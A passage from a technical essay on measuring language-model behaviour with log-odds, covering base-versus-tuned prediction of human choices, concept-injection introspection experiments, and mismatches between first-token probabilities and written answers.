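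### What correlation tolerates

Pearson correlation ignores the average level of the predictions and their spread, both of which affect NLL. The table uses the earlier example of two wordings that lead people to choose a gamble 40% and 60% of the time. It compares a model that matches these rates with four invented tuned versions of it.

| | Log-odds of the gamble, gain and loss | Log-odds effect | NLL | Accuracy | Correlation with choices |
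|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people | −0.41, +0.41 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Sharpened by a factor of 4 | −1.62, +1.62 | 3.24 | 0.83 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Shifted by −2 | −2.41, −1.59 | 0.81 | 1.10 | 50% | 0.20 |
| Effect removed | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% | Undefined |
| Effect reversed | +0.41, −0.41 | −0.81 | 0.75 | 40% | −0.20 |

Even a perfect model's correlation cannot exceed 0.20, because the wording only weakly predicts what any one person will do. The correlation stays at 0.20 after sharpening and after the shift, and changes sign when the effect reverses. NLL ranks the five models in a very different order. The model with no effect and the one with the opposite effect both have better NLL than the two tuned models that kept the effect. Accuracy is the same for the shifted model and the one with no effect.

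With more than two conditions, sharpening and shifts affect correlation somewhat, because they change some probabilities more than others. Suppose people choose the gamble 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in four scenarios, and a base model's probabilities match these rates, giving a correlation of 1. Multiplying the model's log-odds by ten lowers the correlation only to 0.90, while the NLL rises from 0.59 to 2.21. Lowering all the original log-odds by 6 nats instead gives a correlation of 0.93 and an NLL of 2.78.

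In Shapira and colleagues' bargaining results, the correlation fell from 0.45 to −0.03 between the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.35 to −0.36 for Llama-3-70B. Sharpening the probabilities or shifting them uniformly would keep the offers in the same order, from least to most likely to be accepted, so neither plausibly explains the change in the 70B model. Tuning seems to have changed which offers the model predicts people will accept.

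The same tolerance is a disadvantage when we want to know whether an effect became weaker. If tuning had reduced the effect in the table to a tenth of its size, the correlation would still be 0.20. The correlation can also fall while every effect stays the same. For example, if tuning lowers the log-odds of accepting by 1 nat at some stakes and by 5 nats at others, the pooled predictions will match people less well, even though the response to a better offer is unchanged at each stake. Shapira and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the comparison for each setting of the three negotiation-style games. Base models were ahead in every setting with usable pairs, though one bargaining setting was close to even, at 10 to 7.

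### Where tuned models predicted people better

In the first round, before the players had any history, tuned models predicted better than base models in more comparisons, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. Only the bargaining result was statistically significant. From the second round on, base models did better, by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 in the same three games.

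Shapira and colleagues then tested two kinds of one-off decision. On 2,416 matrix games, tuned models predicted people's choices better than base models in 57 comparisons and worse in 14. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, they did better in 62 and worse in 28. The researchers argue that tuning creates a normative bias, moving predictions towards what people ought to do, which helps in simple decisions but not when people retaliate, bluff or build a reputation.

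For the one-shot games, the researchers compared the models' predictions with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium. The average correlation was 0.41 for the tuned models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models', as the explanation would suggest.

Both reversals may be unreliable. In the paper's appendix, every model's correlation with human choices in the one-shot games is between −0.13 and 0.16, which is hard to reconcile with 71 pairs having passed a filter that requires 0.3. The lottery result also depends on the model family. In the appendix, 29 Qwen pairs meet the filter, and the base model is ahead in at least 19 of them. Many of these base models already had correlations above 0.7. Much of the tuned models' advantage comes from families whose base models predicted lottery choices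 poorly, such as Llama-3.1-8B, where the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.67 after tuning. Tuning may have helped those models understand the question without making their predictions more normative.

History may also matter for a simpler reason. After the first round, the prompt contains the participant's own earlier decisions, and a model can predict the next one partly by continuing the pattern. Base models may be better at this because pretraining rewards continuing patterns in text. Psych-201 transcripts also include all the participant's earlier responses, so the same ability could contribute to the base models' lower NLL. Shapira and colleagues tried a prompt without the dialogue history, but it left at most five usable pairs, too few to tell whether this explanation is correct.

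### Predicting an effect and showing it

A model can predict or describe a human bias without having it. A model that perfectly predicted people's choices in the outbreak problem would show a framing effect of 2.2 nats in its token probabilities, even if it almost always picked the sure option when asked for its own choice.

Conversely, a model could switch from the sure option to the gamble in its own answers when the wording changes, as people tend to, but predict a particular participant badly because it doesn't use that person's earlier choices. Predicting a participant well can require a smaller effect than the human average, if the transcript shows that the wording doesn't influence them.

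A base model's own choice is hard to distinguish from its prediction of a person's choice, since everything it writes is a prediction of how a text continues. A tuned model usually answers as an assistant, so the wording of the prompt matters more. Shapira and colleagues' standard prompt asks the model to decide as the participant, which a tuned model could take as a request for its own choice. They therefore also told the models to predict what a participant had decided. Base models still predicted better than tuned models in 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation, so a misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to explain the tuned models' poor predictions.

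A researcher could test whether tuning removed an effect by taking two-condition experiments from Psych-201 and calculating the log-odds effect in each model with two prompts, one asking what a participant chose and one asking for the model's own choice. If tuning reduced the effect only with the second prompt, the model would still contain the information needed to predict people, but its own answers would no longer reflect it. If tuning reduced the effect with both prompts, a worse NLL or correlation could be due to a loss of that information.

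## Reporting a concept injected into the model

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed the prompt. They can also change a model's internal state directly and ask the model whether it detects the change.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced this experiment. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The resulting list of numbers is a vector that represents the concept of bread. In concept injection, the experimenter adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activations during a different conversation. The experimenter tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half of the trials, then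 asks whether it detects one and what it is about.

Lindsey sampled written replies and had another model grade them. A trial counted as a success if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

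### A change that sampling would miss

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a tuned model. They injected a concept vector while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply, then removed it before asking the question. They began the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word was "yes". The model had written nothing, so it could not infer the injection from its own strange output. Any effect had to come from stored results of the earlier processing, which the network uses to process later tokens.

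Averaged over nine concepts, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, a log-odds effect of about 0.4 nats. Detecting this difference from samples would take about 39,000 answers per condition, by the power formula used earlier. With 100 answers per condition, the most likely result is no "yes" answers in either. These figures are approximate because the inputs are rounded. The true probabilities could be 0.15% and 0.35%, which would make the effect 0.85 nats and require about 9,800 answers per condition. They could also both be close to 0.25%, with almost no effect.

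The researchers then added a document to the first message. It explained how a network can draw on its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one, a difference large enough to detect with about 13 answers per condition. In log-odds, the effect was 4.4 nats, the figure that vgel, Vaněk and colleagues give in *Latent Introspection and other open source introspection*, a summary of the work. The document also made the injection's effect larger. If it had only made the model readier to say "yes" in general, the effect would have stayed at 0.4 nats, and the injection would have raised the probability from 0.8% to just 1.2%.

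*Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (2025), an earlier work by the paper's lead author, vgel, gives more precise figures for single concepts. The last column of the table converts these figures to log-odds.

| Prompt and injected concept | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Change in percentage points | Log-odds effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document, "bread" | 0.150% | 0.193% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
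| No document, "cat" | 0.150% | 0.522% | 0.37 | 1.25 |
| Meaningless filler of the same length, "cat" | 0.020% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Document, "cat" | 0.757% | 53.1% | 52.3 | 5.0 |
| Document with wrong location, "cat" | 3.3% | 22.3% | 18.9 | 2.1 |
| Unrelated factual questions with document, "cat" | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.004 | about 1.6 |

Probabilities and log-odds lead to different conclusions about the document. With the filler, the probability of "yes" rose to only 4.2%, so vgel concluded that the longer prompt was not the only reason for the increase. In log-odds, the injection had at least as large an effect with the filler as with the document. A longer message gives the experimenter more tokens to inject into, which may explain most of the effect's growth from 1.25 nats. The document's content seems mainly to have raised the probability of "yes" before injection, so that an effect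 of similar size became visible in the answers. These results cover one concept in one model, and the later paper reports the filler's effect as accuracy, which can also make a large change in log-odds look small near 0%.

Apart from the control questions, all the log-odds behind the table are close to multiples of 0.125, apparently because the software rounded the logits, as with the Qwen3-8B digits. An effect combines four rounded logits, so it could be wrong by up to 0.25 nats. Rounding alone could explain the effect measured for "bread" without the document.

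### Signals in the middle layers

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, to look for the answer inside the network. A model normally converts only its last layer's activations into logits. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's activations, which gives a rough picture of the answer the network would produce if it stopped there.

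The model has 64 layers, and the injection covered layers 21 to 42. The probability of "yes" began to differ between trials with and without an injection only at about layer 48. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability approached 100% after an injection. The last two or three layers then removed most of the difference. In vgel's earlier analysis, the probability also rose in some of these layers without an injection, though less. A high probability at one layer is therefore not enough to show an effect of the injection. Comparison with uninjected trials is as necessary at these layers as at the output.

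Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar pattern in much larger tuned versions of Qwen and Llama. In trials where the model had written that it detected nothing, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, a difference of 2.3 to 6.9 nats, but it fell again in the late layers. On simple questions whose answer is "no", the injection lowered the ratio, so a general tendency to say "yes" does not explain the rise.

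The last layers may help compute the answer, so the reading at layer 60 isn't necessarily a finished answer that they then suppress. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the loss: tuning that discourages claims of unusual abilities, pretraining text in which such claims are rare, and a cautious default for unfamiliar questions. They tested none of these directly, and only the first would be suppression by tuning.

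The middle layers also carry information about which concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues listed the nine concepts in random order, asked the model to choose one by number, and read the probabilities of the numbers at layer 62. They then calculated the mutual information between the injected concept and the choice, which is zero if the two are unrelated and 3.17 bits if the choice is always right. With the most literal description of the injection, it was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it, and the best of 24 prompts reached 1.66. Pure noise could not produce these values. However, Lederman and Mahowald argue that the injected concept may simply persist in the network without the model recognising it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their measurement has this limit. On the prompt with the highest mutual information, the model detected injections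 no better than chance.

### A general drift towards "yes"

The strongest objection is that an injection may disturb the network in a way that makes "yes" more likely as an answer to any question. The log-odds of "yes" would then rise reliably on the detection question even if no information about the injection reached the answer. Measuring the log-odds more precisely wouldn't rule this out, because the rise would be a real effect of the injection.

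Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that injecting a concept can shift Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards answering "YES" even to unrelated questions. They injected a concept into a single sentence, asked whether the model had detected a thought there, and subtracted the logit of "NO" from that of "YES". The difference was −3.96 without an injection, and the strongest injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19. The same injection raised the difference by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

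The two effects were nearly identical across 40 combinations of layer and strength, with a correlation of 0.999. Subtracting the control effect from the detection effect left an average of −0.01. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same result for the same model. Without the control questions, the experiment would have looked like a success, because 97.3% of trials with the strongest injection moved towards "YES". Even with this shift, the average log-odds after the injection were −0.77 (−3.96 + 3.19), so the model would still have said "NO" about twice as often as "YES".

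Lindsey counted answers to unrelated control questions and found no increase in "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used factual control questions with clear answers and found that the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. Neither result rules out a large drift in log-odds. If the log-odds of "yes" on a control question rose by 4.4 nats, as they did on the detection question with the document, its probability could go from 0.001% to 0.08%, a change of less than 0.2 points.

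The last row of the table provides a rough check. With the document, the "cat" injection moved the detection question by 5.0 nats and the control questions by about 1.6, so most of the effect seems specific to the detection question. The control figure is uncertain because the control probabilities have only one significant digit, which allows anything from 1.1 to 2.4 nats. It also comes from an average of probabilities, which gives the most weight to the questions most likely to get a "yes".

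Injection had a visible effect on questions with less certain answers. The later paper includes questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. An injection raised the probability of "yes" on these by up to 25.8 percentage points, and with several prompts the probability changed more on these questions than on the detection question. A change of 25.8 points requires a shift in log-odds of at least 1.1 nats, whatever the starting probability.

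### Choosing control questions

In *Introspection or Entropy*, Sridharan tested the drift in 14 open-weight models. The detection effect minus the control effect averaged only 0.01 nats, but ranged from +4.1 in one small Qwen model to −2.8 in a larger one. Injection also tended to pull the log-odds of "yes" towards zero on every question, weakening both confident "yes" and confident "no" answers. This is the reverse of sharpening, and it means the expected drift depends on a question's log-odds before injection.

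In that case, subtracting the effect on one control question is not enough. Suppose an injection halves the log-odds of three control questions, from −10, −6 and +8 to −5, −3 and +4. If the detection question rises from −4 to −2, the change matches the halving in the controls. If it rises from −4 to 0, the extra 2 nats are specific to the detection question. An experimenter can therefore fit a line to the control questions, as in the earlier comparison of base and tuned models, and measure how far the detection question lies above it.

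This flattening might explain a puzzling result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. When they gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct the explanatory document, it output "yes" 97% of the time without an injection and, as implied by the reported accuracy, about 73% of the time with one. But flattening does not explain everything, because with a poetic document the injection also lowered Qwen's rate of "yes" answers from 47%, already almost even.

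In a reply to Sridharan, vgel pointed out that the 14-model experiment left the vector active while the model answered, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed it first. Removing it should reduce direct interference with the answer, but may not prevent it entirely, since Hahami and colleagues injected only into the sentence and still found a drift towards "yes". However, that drift came from the earliest layers. In the middle layers, where Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected, the answers to both questions moved slightly towards "NO", so the result for Llama does not directly explain the one for Qwen.

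Factual questions can also differ too much from the detection question, because an injection might make a model more willing to claim strange experiences without changing what it says about the Earth or the sun. Lederman and Mahowald therefore asked Qwen3-235B whether it felt as though it had hands. At one of the best combinations of layer and strength, it said yes in 29% of trials. It also agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The detection question still got more "yes" answers at that combination. At many other layers, the model was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself.

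### Tasks that a drift cannot solve

Hahami and colleagues also designed tasks in which answering "yes" doesn't help the model. They showed Llama ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and started the answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE". They compared the logits of the numbers 1 to 10. A drift that raises all ten logits equally cannot change which is highest. They also moved the injection through all ten positions, so a model that always chose the same number would be right 10% of the time.

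The model chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time. In a second task, it correctly identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers swapped the two strengths in each trial to balance out any preference for the first or second sentence. The model passed both tests despite failing the yes-or-no test. Its output clearly depended on the injection, but the researchers could not separate this effect from the drift using the yes-or-no question.

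Accuracy was good only for injections in the first few layers and fell to chance for later ones. An injection that early may have much the same effect as changing the words of the sentence. Attention heads immediately after the injection gave the altered sentence more weight, which could make the model more likely to answer with that sentence's number without detecting the interference.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ask whether accurate detection is more than sensitivity to irregularity. Injecting a concept into one sentence and putting an odd word in another would test this. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Singh and colleagues found that models could not reliably distinguish an injection from a matching change to the text. The localisation task therefore deals with the drift, but does not show whether the model is reporting on its own state.

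### False positives in base models

Lindsey also gave the detection question to base models. They often claimed to detect a thought when none had been injected, and no base model detected injected thoughts at a rate above its false-positive rate. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found the same in the base version of Gemma3-27B by sampling replies at T = 1 and having another model grade them. The base model claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with one, at every injection strength except the highest. The tuned version did so in none of the trials without an injection and in about 39% of those with one.

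The two models reported injected thoughts at almost the same rate but differed clearly in their false positive rates. A uniform shift in log-odds cannot explain this, because it would have lowered both of the base model's rates. Sharpening cannot explain it either, because it would have kept the base model's two nearly equal rates close to each other. Tuning must have changed how the answers depend on the injection.

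The prompt format doesn't seem to explain the base model's false claims. Macar and colleagues gave the base model plain text with the labels "User" and "Assistant", and the tuned model still had no false positives when it received plain text without its chat template. The tuned model did make false claims when the prompt presented the experiment as a story or as a conversation between Alice and Bob. The base model's claims may likewise be predictions of how a text about such an experiment would continue. The prompt says that half of the trials contain an injection, and the base model's rate of 42% is close to that. Changing the stated share to 10% would show whether the base model's rate follows it.

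Although the base model's answers are spread out, its rate of 42.3% is far from the near-zero rate that made the effect hard to detect in Qwen. An effect of 0.4 nats would raise the base model's rate to about 52%, which would take about 370 answers per condition to detect, compared with 39,000 for Qwen. The flat rates are therefore fairly good evidence against a general rise of that size, provided that the grading treated both conditions alike.

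Injection may have changed how often the model answered "yes" without the counts showing it, because injection can make replies incoherent and the grader counted incoherent replies as failures to detect. Suppose an injection raised "yes" to 52.5% of coherent replies but made 20% of all replies incoherent. The measured rate would be 0.8 × 52.5% = 42%, hiding the increase. Effects could also cancel if some concepts made "yes" more likely and others made it less likely. Measuring the log-odds of "yes" against "no" for each concept would reveal both problems.

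Among the open OLMo-3.1-32B checkpoints, discrimination first appears in written reports after DPO. After SFT, the model claimed to detect a thought 11.5 percentage points less often with an injection than without one. After DPO, it did so 9.8 points more often, and its false-positive rate had fallen to about zero. The SFT model failed the task, but the injection did change its reports. Its lower rate of claimed detections with an injection could have come from more incoherent replies, or from flattening if it usually said "yes".

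To find out which part of DPO mattered, Macar and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint further on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO on these pairs produced a difference of +14.4 points, while SFT on only the preferred answers produced −13.5. Applying DPO directly to the base model gave +8.4, so the SFT stage was not necessary. The effect seems to come from comparing better and worse answers, even though the pairs came from general preference data.

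Macar and colleagues also examined parts of the tuned Gemma network that promote "No" by default and become less active after an injection. The most important of these parts responded much more weakly in the base model, which supports the view that tuning built the mechanism. But the researchers chose the parts for their role in the tuned model, so they could have missed a different mechanism in the base model. They found that weakening the tuned model's learned tendency to refuse raised its detection rate.

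The evidence therefore favours a change during tuning over an effect that was already visible in the base model's probabilities, but it does not show that the base model's log-odds are unaffected by the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Hahami and colleagues, and Lederman and Mahowald all read logits only from tuned models. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say that comparing base and tuned versions under their own protocol would be the most direct test of what tuning does, but they leave it for future work.

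Such a comparison would use the same plain prompt for both versions of a model and include control questions with a range of starting log-odds. A result for the base model's detection question that fell on the line fitted to its controls, both at the output and in the middle layers, would be good evidence that the effect is absent before tuning. If the result were above the line, the base model would already respond to the injection in a way that its written reports do not show.

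## Token probabilities against written answers

In the introspection experiment on Qwen, the researchers began the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that "yes" came next. Without that opening, the model might have started with an explanation or a refusal. A probability and a written answer can therefore differ even without sampling noise, because they can come from different points in a reply or from different questions.

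### Sentence likelihood and questions about sentences

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy based their distinction between competence and performance on two ways of testing what a model knows about English. The direct method compares the probabilities of two texts, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The other method asks the model which word is more likely to come next. They tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models on 395 pairs like the archer pair, 735 pairs that differ in grammar ("Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied") and 606 texts with the last word missing.

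Reading token probabilities directly nearly always did at least as well as asking the model questions. The less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the less its results correlated with the direct ones. In a small test in Chinese, however, text-davinci-003 chose the better sentence in about 60% of pairs by direct probability and 80% when asked, perhaps because it needed more Chinese text before it could score a sentence well.

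Hu and Levy used probabilities in both methods. When they asked a model questions, they compared the probabilities of answers such as "1" and "2" rather than sampling replies. The gap between the methods therefore comes from asking a question, not from sampling. A model that fails the question may still have the relevant knowledge in the probabilities it assigns to strings.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, using matched base and tuned models with 7 billion parameters each. The table shows how often each model gave the plausible sentence in a pair a higher log-probability than the implausible one.

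| Implausible sentence | Mistral base | Mistral tuned | Falcon base | Falcon tuned | MPT base | MPT tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher") | 95% | 93% | 97% | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Unusual ("The actor won the battle") | 91% | 93% | 92% | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| Roles swapped ("The boy tutored the nanny") | 82% | 73% | 79% | 74% | 71% | 71% |

Three of the nine differences between base and tuned models are statistically significant. Tuning lowered Mistral's score on swapped roles and Falcon's on impossible events, and raised Mistral's on unusual events. In the first version of *Comparing Plausibility Estimates in Base and Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024), Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues wrote that tuned models did worse on this measure. In the final version, they wrote that tuning generally makes no difference but sometimes lowers the score,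 which fits the table better. Sharpening can't explain the decreases, because it doesn't change which sentence scores higher.

Kauf and colleagues also asked the models about the sentences, using four prompts. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all of them. When Mistral was asked which of two numbered sentences was more plausible, its accuracy on swapped roles rose from 63% before tuning to 84% after it. Measured by likelihood, its accuracy on the same sentences fell by 9 points. These results are compatible, since tuning may have made the model better at answering questions while slightly weakening the link between string probability and plausibility. The improvement also depended on the wording of the prompt. When another prompt asked whether each sentence was plausible, both versions of Mistral scored 50%.

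Likelihood results depend on which words the experimenter scores. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models the sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", either after a sentence about the girl dressing up as a canary or after an irrelevant one. The canary sentence should make "beak" more likely. The relevant context had the expected effect in 90% to 99% of items when the researchers scored only the key word, such as "beak", but in 76% to 84% when they scored the whole sentence. Scoring the whole sentence can dilute the effect because, once "beak" has appeared, the yellow tail is less surprising even after the irrelevant sentence.

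### False beliefs in 41 models

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses log-odds to test whether models take account of what a character knows. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". The researchers measured the log-odds of "garage" against "fridge" and compared them with the log-odds in versions where David is present when the wine is moved. They used 12 such scenarios in 16 versions each, 192 passages in all.

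Of 41 open-weight models, 14 showed a significant effect in the right direction after correction for multiple tests. The effect averaged 1.5 nats across all the models. On average, the models preferred the correct location in 56.4% of passages. The best model did so in 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

Like other measures based on the top answer, accuracy misses an effect that doesn't change which location the model favours. The lack of a significant log-odds effect in 27 models isn't strong evidence that the effect is absent, because there were only 12 scenarios. In a supplementary test, all seven larger models showed the effect.

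Tuning did not significantly predict accuracy. Since plain passages might put tuned models at a disadvantage, Trott and colleagues also gave 21 of them the chat template and a question, "Where does David think the wine is?" They began the answer with "David thinks the wine is in the" and again measured the log-odds of the two locations. Average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve. The prompt format therefore made little difference, but the test does not show what the tuned models would have written on their own.

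### When the first token is not the answer

Multiple-choice tests often take the most probable letter at the start of the reply as the model's answer, but tuned models may start with something else. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the tuned Gemma4-31B, given school maths problems, assigned one opening token a probability of 99.5%. Forcing the model to start with one of the next 19 most likely tokens hardly changed how often it got the answer right, so most of the information about its answer came later in the reply.

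*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the option in the written reply. The study tested six tuned models on 414 opinion questions and on MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. On the opinion questions, the two differed in 66.2% of cases for the 7B Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the 70B one. On MMLU, the 7B model's accuracy was 41.0% when scored on its written answers and 34.9% when scored on its first tokens.

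Refusals caused many of the mismatches. The 7B model refused about half of the opinion questions and every MMLU question on moral scenarios, but the first-token method still assigned it an answer. An example in the prompt could also distort the probabilities. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the 70B model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

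In five of the six models, the written answers also changed less when the researchers shuffled the options. Some of this stability may come from refusals, because a model that refuses every time counts as perfectly consistent. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found written answers more robust where the two methods disagreed and warned against relying on first-token probabilities alone.

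The first token of a reply can match an option letter without being the model's answer. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) give the example "A possible answer could be C", where a first-token reading would record A. They began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the letter after that. This raised the average accuracy of each of eight tuned models across 14 benchmarks, by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Gemma-2-9B improved from 33.9% to 72.1% on MMLU, although an instruction in the prompt alone raised it to 70.2%.

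A fixed opening also makes each option's probability conditional on the reply starting that way, which excludes replies in which the model would have refused. Suppose a model refuses to answer the outbreak question 20% of the time under the gain wording and 60% under the loss wording, and otherwise chooses the gamble 30% of the time. With a fixed opening, the probability of the gamble is 30% under both wordings. In freely written replies, it is 24% under the gain wording and 12% under the loss wording. A researcher needs both measurements to see that the wording changes how often the model answers, but not how often it chooses the gamble when it does.

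### Measurements on newer models

More recent models still give different results with the two methods. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) compared log-probability scores with written answers for eight open-weight models on cybersecurity questions. The median difference on the largest benchmark was only 2.8 points, but two models differed far more. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by log-probability and 45.7% with written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9% respectively.

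Neither method consistently favoured the same model. On a set of 100 computer security questions, Qwen3.6 scored 80% by log-probability and 57% by written answers. When the researchers standardised the prompts, generation settings and answer extraction, its written score rose to 88%, and Gemma-4's rose from 59% to 90%. Much of the original gap therefore came from how they had collected the written answers. Extraction alone can have a large effect. On the largest benchmark, one model scored 0.3% when its reply had to match the correct letter exactly and 80% when it only had to start with that letter.

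*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) recommends ranking options by likelihood because this avoids such extraction failures and the randomness of sampling. It also argues that this reduces the influence of option order. But evidence from tuned models favours written answers. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) produced 32 million simulated survey answers with 10 open-weight models. They checked whether a model gave the same answer when they reversed the options or replaced their full text with letters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models with 32 to 70 billion parameters scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when they had to write one of the valid options in a fixed format. These written answers also matched individual voters better in three surveys of vote choice.

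Sometimes the model is answering a different question at the position where the experimenter reads the probabilities. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The options were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one test of Qwen3-4B, the most probable first token was an answer letter for 118 of 120 prompts. The model was about to answer the quoted question before making its forecast, and the median total probability of the five numbers was about 10⁻¹⁵.

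Rescaling the five probabilities still produced a forecast. The researchers evaluated these forecasts with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen question answered correctly gets a higher forecast than one answered incorrectly. The average AUC across three Qwen3 models was 0.49, and guessing would give 0.50. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average to 0.62, but the forecasts still had a slightly higher mean squared error than always predicting 50%.

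Comparing two options can be informative even when their option mass is low. Guo and colleagues also studied a widely used test in which a model judges whether its own answer is true. On a set of trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ at the position where the software read the probabilities. The probability of "True" alone predicted correctness slightly worse than chance, but comparing it with the probability of "False" gave an AUC of 0.86. After a fixed opening that made the answer labels likely, the AUC was 0.87. The ratio between two very unlikely tokens was therefore informative in this test, though not in the forecasting task. A low option mass is a reason to doubt a reading, but finding out whether the reading is wrong requires an independent check such as this one.

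A high option mass can also mislead. When the researchers added a space before each of five numerical ratings, the option mass for Qwen3-4B rose from about 0.001% to 99%. But all five ratings now started with the same token, the space, so its probability could not distinguish them. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) found another tokenisation problem in a medical model that answers questions about images. The scoring program treated ">" and the answer letter as two tokens, whereas the model normally wrote them as one. The top-scoring option differed from the written answer on 906 of 1,500 questions. Scoring the tokens that the model generates avoids this mismatch.

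### Models that reason before answering

When a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning. Let x be the prompt, t a reasoning trace and a an answer. The overall probability of the answer is an average over all the traces the model could write:

p(a|x) = Σ_t p(t|x) p(a|x, t) = E[p(a|x, t)]

There are far too many traces to list, so a researcher has to sample some. For K traces drawn at the temperature of interest, the estimate is

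p̂(a|x) = (1/K) Σ_k p(a|x, t_k)

where p(a|x, t_k) is the probability of the answer immediately after trace k. If the model usually writes a phrase before its answer, the researcher can let it write the phrase or add a fixed one to every trace.

After a single reasoning trace, the model usually puts nearly all its probability on one answer, because the trace tends to end with a conclusion that the model then repeats. Suppose 70% of traces end with the conclusion that A is right, and the model then gives A a probability of 99.9%. The other 30% end with the conclusion that B is right, and the model then gives A a probability of 0.1%. The overall probability of A is about 70%, so the correct log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 nats. A researcher who measured the probability after only one trace would get either +6.9 or −6.9 nats.

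The experimenter has to average the probabilities before converting them to log-odds. In the example, averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.7 × 6.9 − 0.3 × 6.9 = 2.8 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 94%. The advice for option orders was the reverse, because averaging log-odds there removed a letter bias that the experimenter didn't want to measure. Variation between traces is part of how the model chooses its answer, so the result should include it.

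Reading the final probabilities may be hardly more precise than counting answers, because the benefit depends on how much uncertainty remains when the reasoning ends. In the example, the probability after each trace is nearly 0 or 1, so 100 traces give a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points with either method. If the probability of A were instead 60% after half the traces and 80% after the rest, reading the probabilities would need about a twentieth as many traces as counting to reach the same precision.

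Suppression is harder to detect in reasoning models. In the earlier example of a six-nat shift, two readings of the log-odds replaced 39,000 samples. If a reasoning model chooses the gamble only after rare traces containing arguments for it, the researcher again has to sample about 19,500 traces per wording to find them.

With the reasoning turned off, the measurement would again take little compute, but it would show only what the model answers without reasoning. Copying one reasoning trace into both prompts shows how the wording affects the final step when the reasoning is the same, but leaves out any effect the wording has on the reasoning itself.

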